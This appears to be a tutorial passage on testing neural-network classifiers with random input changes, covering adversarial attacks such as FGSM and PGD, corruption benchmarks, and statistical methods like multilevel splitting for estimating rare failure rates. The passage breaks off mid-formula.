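# Testing Classifiers with Random Input Changes: Which Failures Persist

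## Classifiers, adversarial examples and two kinds of failure

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers in the research literature are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. They make few mistakes on inputs that resemble those examples, but they can still mislabel an input that differs only slightly from one they get right. One way to look for such errors with little computation is to change an input at random a few hundred times and count how often the classifier returns the wrong label. Some failures recur in nearly all the variants, while others disappear when the pixels change slightly.

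Roughly speaking, only the recurring failures matter when the changes come from a dirty lens or a noisy sensor. This is much less clear when the changes come from someone who wants the classifier to fail.

### Inputs, scores and the decision boundary

A greyscale image is a list of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072. Just as two numbers give a point on a map, the 784 numbers of a digit image give a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Images that differ only slightly are close together in this space.

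The network turns the point into a list of scores, one per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. Suppose a handwritten 3 gets 4.1 for "3", 3.6 for "8" and less for everything else. The label is "3", with half a point to spare. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, fold this comparison into a single number:

s(x) = max over i ≠ c of ( zᵢ(x) − z_c(x) )

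Here zᵢ(x) is the score of class i, and c is the label of the original image. For the handwritten 3, s = 3.6 − 4.1 = −0.5. The label stays the same while s is negative, and when s reaches zero, another class has the same score as c. The points where the two highest scores tie form a surface called the decision boundary, with "3" on one side and "8" on the other. Testing a classifier with small changes to an input probes where this boundary lies relative to that input.

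### Norm balls

There are two common ways to measure how small a change to an input is. Take an image of four pixels whose values change from 0.20, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.10 to 0.23, 0.76, 0.50 and 0.10. The changes are 0.03, −0.04, 0 and 0. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares, or √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest single change, ignoring sign, or 0.04.

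The norm ball of radius ε around an image is the set of all images within distance ε of it. With two pixels, the ℓ2 ball is a disc and the ℓ∞ ball is a square. The four-pixel image above falls inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.045 but outside an ℓ2 ball of the same radius. An ℓ∞ limit allows every pixel to change by up to ε, whereas an ℓ2 limit allows large changes to a few pixels if the rest stay the same. The two limits differ greatly in high dimensions. A common ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing all 3,072 values by the full amount stays within that limit but gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, so a radius means very little unless the distance is named.

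Testers keep the changes small so that they are label-preserving, meaning that the correct label stays the same. Keeping changes small doesn't guarantee this, especially if the limit is chosen carelessly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, criticise an earlier evaluation that allowed each pixel to change by 0.7. Any limit above 0.5 lets a tester turn every image a uniform grey, from which no classifier can recover a digit.

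The same work includes a picture of what goes wrong when the limit is sensible. A straight line separates two groups of points without error, but some of the small squares drawn around the points extend across it. The classifier mislabels every input in the part of a square that lies on the wrong side, even though it labels all the original points correctly.

### How attacks find these inputs

By 2004 people had shown that adding a few innocent words could get spam past email filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that image networks could be fooled too, although many researchers had hoped that more complex classifiers would be harder to fool. The paper introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. An attack is a procedure that searches for adversarial examples within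 a stated limit on the change.

Starting from an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r, in ℓ2 distance, that makes the classifier label x + r as l while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated it with a general-purpose optimisation routine. It succeeded for every sample on every network they studied, usually with changes that people can barely see. On handwritten digits, they compared these chosen changes with random noise. Chosen changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, treat this as the general pattern: classifiers that fail under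 worst-case changes can be fairly robust to random ones.

A much faster attack followed. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the loss, a number L(θ, x, y) that is high when a network with weights θ does badly on input x with correct label y. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small shift does harm, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by ε in its harmful direction, all in one step:

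x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y) )

Each pixel contributes very little, but the contributions add up. If a linear classifier has n inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts its score by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even if ε is fixed. On a photograph, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change the label given by GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time. On MNIST, with a much larger ε of 0.25, a simple linear classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the altered digits. A neural network mislabelled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

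One step in a straight line can overshoot or miss, since the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made their standard attack, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

The symbol Π stands for projection back into the norm ball. For an ℓ∞ ball, if a pixel differs from its original value by more than ε, the projection sets it to the nearest allowed value. The search usually starts from a random point in the ball, and a tester can restart it from other points.

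PGD's extra steps let it find adversarial examples that FGSM misses. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks within the 8/255 limit. It labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which an attack finds an adversarial example. On these figures, it was roughly 36% for FGSM and 48% for PGD. PGD may have missed some adversarial examples too.

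In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) describe accuracy under attack as an upper bound on true robustness, since someone may yet find a stronger attack. They include a network with ordinary training that labels 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 0% under attacks within the usual size limit. They conclude that, more than a decade after the discovery of adversarial examples, networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

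### Two failing images

Suppose a tester has two images that the classifier mislabels but a person reads correctly at a glance. Image A is a handwritten 3 that the classifier labels "8", and image B is a 7 that it labels "1". The tester chooses a perturbation distribution, which is the rule for drawing random variants of an image. This rule adds an independent random amount between −0.05 and 0.05 to every pixel, which leaves the digits legible. The tester then draws 200 variants of each image and runs them all through the classifier.

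The classifier mislabels 3 of the 200 variants of A and 170 of the 200 variants of B. The local failure rate is the probability that a random variant of a given input gets the wrong label, so we can estimate it at about 1.5% for A and 85% for B. The failure at A is a brittle failure, meaning that it disappears under most random variants of the failing input. The failure at B is a persistent failure, meaning that its local failure rate exceeds a threshold fixed in advance, such as one half. (Some authors call this a "robust failure", which can be confused with a robust classifier.) These two failures are easy to classify, but a count of 104 out of 200 is so close to one half that classifying it would require a statistical rule.

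A lies near the decision boundary, in a thin region that the classifier labels "8", and nearly all the inputs around that region are labelled "3". B lies well inside a region where the classifier always gives the wrong label. A classifier that took a vote over noisy copies of its input would very probably get A right and B wrong. Under suitable conditions, such a vote comes with a mathematical guarantee.

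Whether a failure is brittle or persistent depends partly on the perturbation distribution. If the noise is only a thousandth of a grey level, A will probably fail in nearly every variant too, and if it is large enough, B may recover. The classifier also still gets A itself wrong, despite classifying 197 of its variants correctly, and will return "8" every time it is given that exact image.

### Three questions, and who needs the answers

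A tester who studies small changes to an input may want to know any of the following.

- Does any failure exist nearby?
- How large a share of nearby inputs fail?
- Does a known failure survive random change?

A classifier has worst-case robustness if no failure exists, meaning that it mislabels no input in the norm ball. One adversarial example is enough to disprove this, but confirming it takes a proof. Webb and colleagues point out that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no method is likely to scale well to large networks.

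If f(x) is the label the classifier correctly gives the original image x, and X′ is a random variant of x, then the share of failing inputs is the probability P( f(X′) ≠ f(x) ). One minus this probability is called probabilistic robustness. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) argues that the probability is more informative than a yes-or-no answer about whether an adversarial example exists. It is zero if the perturbation distribution cannot produce an adversarial example, and otherwise it measures how likely a random variant is to be one.

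These two questions can have very different answers for the same classifier. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so in practice the test cannot distinguish this system from one that never fails, though an attack might still find a failure.

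A known failure can be rare among random variants of the clean original and still persist under random changes, because persistence is measured on variants of the failing image. The failing region might occupy a billionth of the ball around a clean 7, but a search could still find an image like B, which fails in 85% of the slightly noisier copies made from it.

An engineer who worries about sensor noise mostly needs to know what share of noisy inputs cause failures. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle. The network will almost certainly have some failures, so finding one doesn't help decide whether to put the car on the road. Knowing that the probability of failure is below an accepted level of risk would help. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) similarly counts only pairs of nearby inputs that the real world is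 likely to produce. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, calls the probabilistic view the more practical one.

According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), worst-case robustness reduces ordinary accuracy and can require an arbitrarily large number of training examples, while for some classes of problem probabilistic robustness needs no more examples than ordinary learning does. That seems a good reason for an engineer not to aim for worst-case robustness by default, but it doesn't show that worst-case failures won't occur. Carlini and colleagues recommend worst-case testing even where no attacker exists, because real environments are hard to predict and a system that withstands a deliberate search will probably withstand accidents too.

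A defender who faces an attacker needs to know whether any failure exists that the attacker could find and use. Answering that requires a threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one. A malware author, for example, wants a malicious program to be labeled harmless, not the reverse. Threat models often limit the attacker to changes within a norm ball, but a malware author can change as much of the file as he likes, provided the program still does its damage.

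An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where he has the network and its weights, to black-box access, where he may only be able to send queries and read the labels. The attack-resistant CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy against seven steps of PGD computed on the network itself, and 64.2% when the attacker had to compute them on a separately trained copy. Carlini and colleagues still advise defenders to assume the attacker has full knowledge, because designs rarely stay secret. They also insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

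An attack success rate is almost meaningless without a threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, makes the same point about robots and vehicles. Similarly, an engineer's estimate of failure probability needs a stated perturbation distribution. A failure probability of one in ten thousand under faint pixel noise does not show how often the classifier fails in fog.

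The engineer and the defender can both use a test of whether a known failure survives random change. A persistent failure will probably recur in the next few camera frames, so the engineer puts it at the top of the repair list. The defender learns whether an adversarial image could survive changes on the way to the classifier, such as printing, a second photograph or compression. Images often do change on the way, but if the attacker can upload a file that reaches the classifier unaltered, image A works as well for him as image B.

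## Choosing the random changes

A failure rate always depends on the perturbation distribution, so a tester can usually get a reassuring figure by choosing a gentle one.

Ibrahim and Salama (2026), in *ACTS*, give an example from outside image recognition. They tested programs that use a file's encrypted bytes to guess which of seven methods encrypted it. One was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It got 61.6% of 700 files right, compared with 14.3% for blind guessing. They then altered the files and measured the flip rate, the share of inputs whose predicted label changes. Altering one random byte per file flipped 4.3% of the forest's answers, and altering ten flipped 8.6%. Putting 16 zero bytes at the front flipped 76.1%, so someone who had tried only the random bytes would have called the forest stable.

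Ibrahim and Salama ran the same tests on a crude heuristic that uses only the length of the file. If the length is a multiple of 8 bytes but not of 16, the heuristic predicts the DES family of ciphers, which work in 8-byte blocks. If it is a multiple of 16, the heuristic predicts the AES family, which uses 16-byte blocks. A few further rules cover the other ciphers. The heuristic's flip rate was 0% under all three changes, but it was wrong about half the time. Ibrahim and Salama call this robustness vacuous, because the heuristic never uses the bytes that the tester changes. The choice to add 16 bytes also favored the heuristic, because it doesn't affect whether a length is a multiple of 8 or 16. A prefix of five zeros would probably have flipped many of its answers. When they manipulated the file sizes, every answer flipped, including all of the forest's.

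A flip rate means little without an accuracy figure, since a program that always gives the same answer never flips. Whether 4.3% or 76.1% is the relevant figure for the forest depends on where the changes come from. A transmission error can easily corrupt one byte. Encrypted data looks random, so the chance that it starts with 16 zero bytes is about 1 in 2¹²⁸, but someone disguising a file can easily add them.

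### Noise on every pixel

Gaussian noise is the simplest choice for images and other numeric data. For each pixel, the tester draws an independent random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ and adds it to the pixel's value. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) links this kind of noise to photographs taken in poor light.

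Images A and B were tested with uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball, which makes every amount of change up to the limit equally likely. This is a reasonable model of rounding, where the error can lie anywhere within half a step. To get uniform noise on an ℓ2 sphere, the tester draws Gaussian noise and rescales it to ℓ2 length r. This noise is useful for comparing random changes with an attack of the same size, though it doesn't match any obvious physical disturbance.

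In high dimensions, random changes drawn from the whole ℓ2 ball are almost as large as those drawn from its surface. The share of an n-dimensional ball that lies within a fraction t of its radius is tⁿ. With two input values, 98% of the ball lies within 99% of the radius. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the share is about 4 in 100 trillion, so practically every draw lands next to the surface. Gaussian noise also has a nearly constant length, close to σ√n. For σ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the length is about 5.5 and typically varies by only 0.07.

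On a colour photograph, Gaussian noise with σ = r/√n, uniform noise inside an ℓ2 ball of radius r, and uniform noise on the ball's surface are nearly the same test. None of them tests inputs at distance r/2, which have to be drawn separately with a smaller σ or r.

### Blur, weather and compression

Fog and dirty lenses don't change each pixel independently. Hendrycks and Dietterich built the ImageNet-C benchmark to cover such disturbances. They took the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, and corrupted each one in 15 ways at five levels of severity.

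- The noise corruptions are Gaussian noise, shot noise (which comes from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (which bit errors can cause).
- The blurs imitate a lens out of focus, frosted glass, a fast-moving camera and a camera rushing toward the object.
- The weather corruptions are snow, frost on the lens, fog, and changes of brightness with the daylight.
- The digital ones are altered contrast, stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

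Fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates aren't comparable across corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. If E(s, c) is a network's error rate under corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = [ E(1, c) + … + E(5, c) ] / [ the same sum for AlexNet ]

Suppose a network's error rates in fog, from mildest to thickest, are 30, 35, 40, 50 and 60%, and AlexNet's are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The network's corruption error for fog is the sum of its rates divided by the sum of AlexNet's, 215/350, or 61%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 corruptions, and AlexNet's is 100% by definition.

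ResNet-50, a much stronger network, had an mCE of 76.7, with corruption errors ranging from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted glass. SqueezeNet made slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean photographs, but its mCE was 104.4, mostly because of a 134 on JPEG compression. A network that makes fewer errors on all images will also have a lower mCE, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also subtracted each network's clean error before dividing, to measure how much error corruption adds. By this measure, they found negligible change from AlexNet to the ResNets.

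The companion benchmark ImageNet-P measures stability under smaller changes. Each photograph starts a sequence of more than 30 frames. In most sequences a small change accumulates, such as the picture sliding sideways by one pixel per frame. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs that the classifier labels differently. For noise, where the frames don't build on each other, each frame is compared with the clean one instead. The "flip rate" is the flip probability divided by AlexNet's, so 50% means half as many flips as AlexNet, whereas 50% in *ACTS* would mean half of all files.

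Counting flips between neighbouring frames is a poor way to detect persistent failures. If the label switches once in the middle of a 31-frame sequence and stays wrong, the flip probability is 1/30, or about 3%. If it alternates between right and wrong on every frame, about as many labels are wrong, but the flip probability is 100%.

In late 2019, *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* reported significant gains on both benchmarks. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C no longer does what Hendrycks and Dietterich intended, which was to test networks on corruptions absent from their training data. Today's models learn from huge collections of web images that already contain blur, noise and JPEG artefacts, so a good score may only mean that the model saw similar corruptions in training.

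Li and colleagues evaluated 58 vision models and found average accuracy on ImageNet-C close to or above 60%, with many models getting similar scores near the top of a 16-class version. The team's replacement benchmark uses six deliberately artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and separates models much better. Scores for nine models with web-scale training had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on older benchmarks. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones probably score even higher on ImageNet-C.

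### Rotation and translation

A crooked camera or an off-centre object changes where things appear in an image without changing their colours. A person hardly notices a small rotation, but it can produce a large ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance because so many pixels take on new values. A norm ball small enough to suit pixel noise will therefore exclude many harmless rotations.

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image in each direction. With only three parameters, one angle and two shifts, they could test a grid of 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 combinations on each image and record whether any fooled the classifier. They compared this grid search with a single random draw, the worst of ten random draws, and 200 steps of a gradient search like PGD. For networks with standard training, accuracy was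 as follows.

| | Unaltered | One random draw | Worst of 10 draws | Gradient search | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |

Gradient searches work poorly for rotations and shifts, though they usually find something close to the worst case for pixel changes. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as one random draw of angle and shift, and ten random draws lowered it far more. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many small peaks where a gradient search gets stuck.

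The CIFAR-10 figures also show that failures are concentrated in some images. If every image had the same 60.9% chance of being classified correctly after a random change, fewer than 1% would be classified correctly after all ten. The actual figure was 20.1%, so some images must be classified correctly after nearly every change while others fail often. The grid results fit this pattern: most images had only a few failing combinations, but a significant fraction failed on at least 20% of them.

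Robustness to one kind of change didn't carry over to the other. An MNIST network that Engstrom and colleagues had trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks kept only 1.2% accuracy on the grid, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary network. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) cites several other studies in which worst-case accuracy fell sharply even for small sets of transformations.

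### Matching the conditions of use

An engineer who wants to know how often a classifier will fail in use has to decide how common each disturbance is. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average over corruptions c, drawn from a distribution C that approximates how often each occurs:

E over c ∼ C of P( f(c(x)) = y )

The mean corruption error (mCE) gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, which is convenient for ranking networks but doesn't reflect the conditions in any particular place. Suppose a roadside camera has clear weather 90% of the time, fog 8% and snow 2%, and its classifier gets 95%, 70% and 40% right in these conditions. Its accuracy is 91.9% when weighted by how often each condition occurs, while the plain average is 68.3%. The weighted figure better predicts accuracy over a typical year, but it hides the classifier's poor accuracy in snow, so an engineer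 would want both.

Data other than images often needs its own rule for choosing the changes. Take a classifier that predicts fog at an airport from temperature, humidity and wind speed. These readings have different units, so using the same σ for all of them makes no sense. The tester can base the random changes to each reading on the known error of its instrument, keep humidity below 100%, and then estimate how likely a realistic error is to change the forecast. This requires someone who knows the instruments, but no access to the classifier's internals. For text, the equivalent changes are typing errors and replaced words.

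*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lane detector may work in fog and with motion blur but fail when both occur together. Three disturbances with six severity levels each, including zero, make 6³ = 216 combinations, and each combination requires running the classifier on a whole test set. If the disturbances acted independently, a tester could multiply the accuracies measured under each one, so 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would give 0.504 for all three at once.

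Disturbances often interact, so Arif and colleagues run only the 91 tests with at most two disturbances and train a random forest on the results to predict the other 125. Across four image tasks and one language task, they report an aggregate error below 7%, with 60 to 80% fewer runs of the classifier. The error is that low partly because the average includes combinations they had measured. Where all three disturbances have severity 3 or more, every result is a prediction, and the largest error was 0.109. That seems good enough for finding weak spots, though not for certifying that a car can drive in fog and rain. The approach also depends on the three-way effects showing up in tests of pairs. If a tester suspects that they don't, running a few three-way combinations improves the predictions.

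### Checking that the label survives

All of these tests assume that the changes preserve the correct label. If the correct label changes, the tester counts right answers as failures. For example, a handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, but a test that still uses "6" as the correct label marks the answer "9" wrong. If 5% of the variants have a new correct label, a perfect classifier gets a failure rate of 5%, while a classifier that always repeats the old label gets 0%. Flip rates have the same problem, even though the tester doesn't need the correct label to calculate them.

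A severe change, such as very thick fog, can also hide the object completely, and dividing by AlexNet's errors doesn't correct for that. Rotation causes a milder version of this problem because it pushes the corners of a picture out of the frame. To check whether the missing corners explained their results, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep every pixel in view and trained new networks on the bordered images. Worst-case accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, so the missing corners didn't explain the failures.

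The most direct check is to ask people. Li and colleagues removed photographs that contained objects from more than one of their 16 classes, then showed 19 people distorted images for 2.5 seconds each and collected 11,400 answers. They had set the highest severity of each distortion at the level where either people or a standard vision network did no better than chance. The best models matched or outperformed the best people. An image may therefore contain enough information to identify the object even when people can't, so human failure alone doesn't prove that a test is unfair.

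Human checks are slow, so Arif and colleagues also tried automatic ones. For images they used the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which measures how much a set of altered images differs from the originals. On driving scenes, images with a KID of up to about 0.06 generally looked valid to them. On CIFAR-10, images with the same KID could be recognizable or unrecognizable to people, and some images with a higher KID were easier to identify than others with a lower one. The score describes a whole set of images, so someone still has to look at a sample of the failing variants.

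## Estimating how often a classifier fails around one input

Testing 200 variants each of images A and B gave estimated local failure rates of 1.5% and 85%. That sample is large enough to distinguish these two images, but too small to distinguish an image that fails on one in ten thousand variants from one that never fails.

### Counting failures

Let x be an input with correct label y, and let X′ be a random variant of it, drawn from the perturbation distribution. The indicator 1[ … ] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The local failure rate is the expected value of this indicator:

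p(x) = E( 1[ f(X′) ≠ y ] ) = P( f(X′) ≠ y )

In *PRBench*, a benchmark that compares training methods, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) define probabilistic robustness, or 1 − p(x), as the probability that a random variant of the input gets the correct label. They interpret this as a long-run frequency, the share of variants that would keep the correct label in an endless series of independent draws. Levy and Katz (2021) also estimate the probability that a random change causes a misclassification in *RoMA*.

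Some definitions replace y with the label that the classifier gave the original image. The two versions agree if the classifier got the original right, but can differ widely if it didn't. If all 170 mislabelled variants of image B get the same wrong label as B, "1", B's rate is 85% by the first definition and 15% by the second.

The Monte Carlo estimate of p is the obvious one. The tester draws N independent variants, counts the k that fail, and divides:

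p̂ = k / N

On average this estimate equals the true rate p, and its typical error with N variants is √( p(1 − p)/N ), or about 2.5 percentage points for image B. The formula doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network, so 200 variants are as informative about a large photograph as about a small digit.

A margin of error in percentage points isn't much use when the failure rate p is tiny. With N variants, the typical error as a fraction of p is about 1/√(pN), so estimating p to within 10% takes about 100/p variants. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, give the example of a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, which takes about 10 million runs of the classifier to estimate that precisely.

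### Intervals for small counts

A common way to report uncertainty is to give the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For image A this gives 1.5% ± 1.7%. The lower end is negative, which is impossible for a rate, because the approximation behind the method is inaccurate when the number of failures is close to zero.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which two statisticians of those names published in 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities instead. It excludes every true rate that would make the observed count too surprising. For k failures in N variants, its ends p_L and p_U at 95% confidence are the solutions of

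P( k or more failures, if the rate is p_L ) = 0.025

P( k or fewer failures, if the rate is p_U ) = 0.025

A's interval runs from 0.3% to 4.3%. If the true rate were 4.3%, the chance of seeing 3 or fewer failures in 200 variants would be only 2.5%, and if it were 0.3%, the chance of seeing 3 or more would also be 2.5%. Calculated the same way, B's interval runs from 79% to 90%. At least 95% of intervals constructed this way contain the true rate, whatever it is. They are usually somewhat wider than necessary, because failure counts are whole numbers and the coverage can't be made exactly 95% for every true rate.

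An engineer who wants to show that a rate is low only needs the upper end, and can spend the whole 5% on it. The calculation is then very easy if no variant fails. The chance of N successes in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If a tester sees no failures in 100 variants, the upper bound is 2.95%, or about 3%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million variants with no failures.

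One failure among the 3 million variants raises the bound to about 1.6 in a million. The tester can't then keep sampling until the bound falls, because the 95% confidence level applies to a sample size fixed in advance. To allow for one failure, the tester has to plan for about 4.7 million variants from the start.

Three million runs may take too long, depending on the network, the hardware and the number of images. Webb and colleagues needed about an hour for 5 million runs of a DenseNet, an image network with about 2 million parameters. At that speed, 3 million runs take 36 minutes for one image and about 250 days for a test set of 10,000 images. Newer hardware is faster, but many current networks are far larger.

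### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

Direct sampling records only whether each variant fails. The score s(x), which is zero at the decision boundary, also indicates how close each variant is to failing. A variant with a score of −0.05 is closer to failing than one with −0.5, even though the classifier gets both right.

Multilevel splitting uses these near misses. Kahn and Harris introduced it in 1951 to estimate how often particles get through a barrier, and Webb and colleagues adapted a later version, adaptive multilevel splitting, to neural networks. Engineers also call it subset simulation, as *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) notes. The idea is to place a rising series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0 between ordinary scores and failure, and to write the small probability as a product of larger ones:

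P( s ≥ 0 ) = P( s ≥ L₁ ) × P( s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁ ) × … × P( s ≥ 0 given s ≥ L_{K−1} )

The procedure chooses the levels as it goes.

1. Draw N variants from the perturbation distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top tenth of the variants reach, or at zero if that score is above zero. Record the share of variants at or above the level.
3. Discard the variants below the level, and copy randomly chosen survivors until there are N variants again.
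4. Move each copy by a random walk. At every step, propose a small random change and accept it only if the result is still in the norm ball and still scores at or above the level. Otherwise the copy stays where it is.
5. Return to step 2, and stop once the level is zero. The estimate is the product of the recorded shares.

The acceptance rule in step 4 is for uniform noise. Other perturbation distributions need the more general Metropolis-Hastings rule, which also accounts for how likely the old and new variants are.

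The classifier labels the handwritten 3 from earlier correctly, with a score of −0.5. Suppose a tester runs the procedure on this image with 1,000 variants and gets these results.

| Round | Level | Share at or above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.36 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.24 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 3 | −0.16 | 10% | 0.001 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 10% | 0.0001 |
| 5 | −0.03 | 10% | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 0 | 30% | 0.000003 |

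The estimated failure rate is 3 in a million. If the tester moves each copy 100 times between rounds, the procedure runs the classifier about 500,000 times. The tester could expect one or two failures in the same number of direct draws.

In the ideal case where the moved copies are as good as independent draws, we can also calculate how precise the estimate is. A round with share P has a squared relative error of (1 − P)/(NP), which is 0.009 for each of the first five rounds and 0.0023 for the last. These add up to 0.047, so the estimate has a relative error of about 22%. Direct sampling would need about 7 million runs to match that. For a failure ten times rarer, splitting needs one more round of 100,000 runs, while direct sampling needs ten times as many runs as before.

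If the true rate is zero, the levels rise toward zero without reaching it, and the original procedure never ends. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the product falls below a cutoff and report the rate as zero. A reported zero means only that the estimated rate is below the cutoff. A positive estimate is firmer evidence because the procedure has found failing inputs that anyone can check.

They tested this on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal methods can handle a network this small, so the right answers were known for all 500 properties in the benchmark. Of these, 172 had inputs that violated them. Splitting gave the right answer every time, typically in about 3 seconds. Direct sampling took about 3 minutes for 10 billion samples and still missed the 8 rarest violations. On the DenseNet, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and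 agreed with the hour-long direct estimates.

In another experiment, Webb and colleagues used a provable-defence method to train an MNIST network to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1, and measured failure rates around 50 test images during training. Robustness to random changes of up to 0.2 improved, but robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data. A yes-or-no check for failures at 0.3 could easily have missed this decline if failures existed around most of the images throughout training.

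### Testing against a fixed limit

Often an engineer only needs some assurance that the failure rate is below a limit. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turn splitting into a test for this. The user chooses a critical rate p_c and the risk α of passing a classifier whose failure rate is above p_c.

The procedure can keep as few as two variants. With two, each step discards the one with the lower score and replaces it with a moved copy of the other. With N variants, the natural logarithm of the remaining probability falls by 1/N per step on average, so two variants need about 46 steps to reach 10⁻¹⁰. The number of steps needed varies by chance, so for α = 1% the test allows 64. If neither variant has failed by then, the classifier passes.

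For a critical rate of 10⁻³⁰, the limit rises only to 167 steps. Each step includes a few dozen moves, and each move runs the classifier once. Tit and colleagues estimate that this takes about four orders of magnitude fewer runs in total than Webb and colleagues' typical settings.

The ImageNet experiments used 100 correctly classified photographs for each of two networks, with p_c = 10⁻¹⁵. With uniform noise of up to 0.02 per pixel, testing ResNet-50 on one photograph took an average of 1,537 runs and 34 seconds, and 81% of the photographs passed. With noise of up to 0.06, 59% passed. Direct sampling would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ failure-free runs per photograph to support the same claim, that the failure probability is below p_c.

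Passing the statistical test doesn't prove that a classifier never fails around an input. Tit and colleagues compared their test with a complete formal verifier on 225 cases from ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Both methods passed 107 cases, but the statistical test also passed 9 that the verifier rejected, even with p_c = 10⁻⁵⁰. They attribute this to p_c still being too high, meaning that the violations were rarer than 10⁻⁵⁰. The random walk may instead have been unable to reach the failing inputs. Ten repeat runs gave the same decisions, which fits either explanation.

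On MNIST, for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1, a fast but incomplete verifier proved 22% of images safe, while 85% passed the statistical test. Images that passed the test but were not proved safe may be completely safe even though the verifier couldn't prove it, or they may have failures that random changes almost never hit.

### Why steps of a random walk carry less information

The 1% risk in this test is calculated as if each moved copy were a new independent draw from the region above the current level. Tit and colleagues prove that the procedure approaches this ideal as the number of moves grows, but they used only 20 to 40 moves per step in their experiments.

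Their own method of moving makes the problem easy to see. If Z is the current noise and G is fresh Gaussian noise of the same size, the proposed new noise is

Z′ = (Z + sG) / √(1 + s²)

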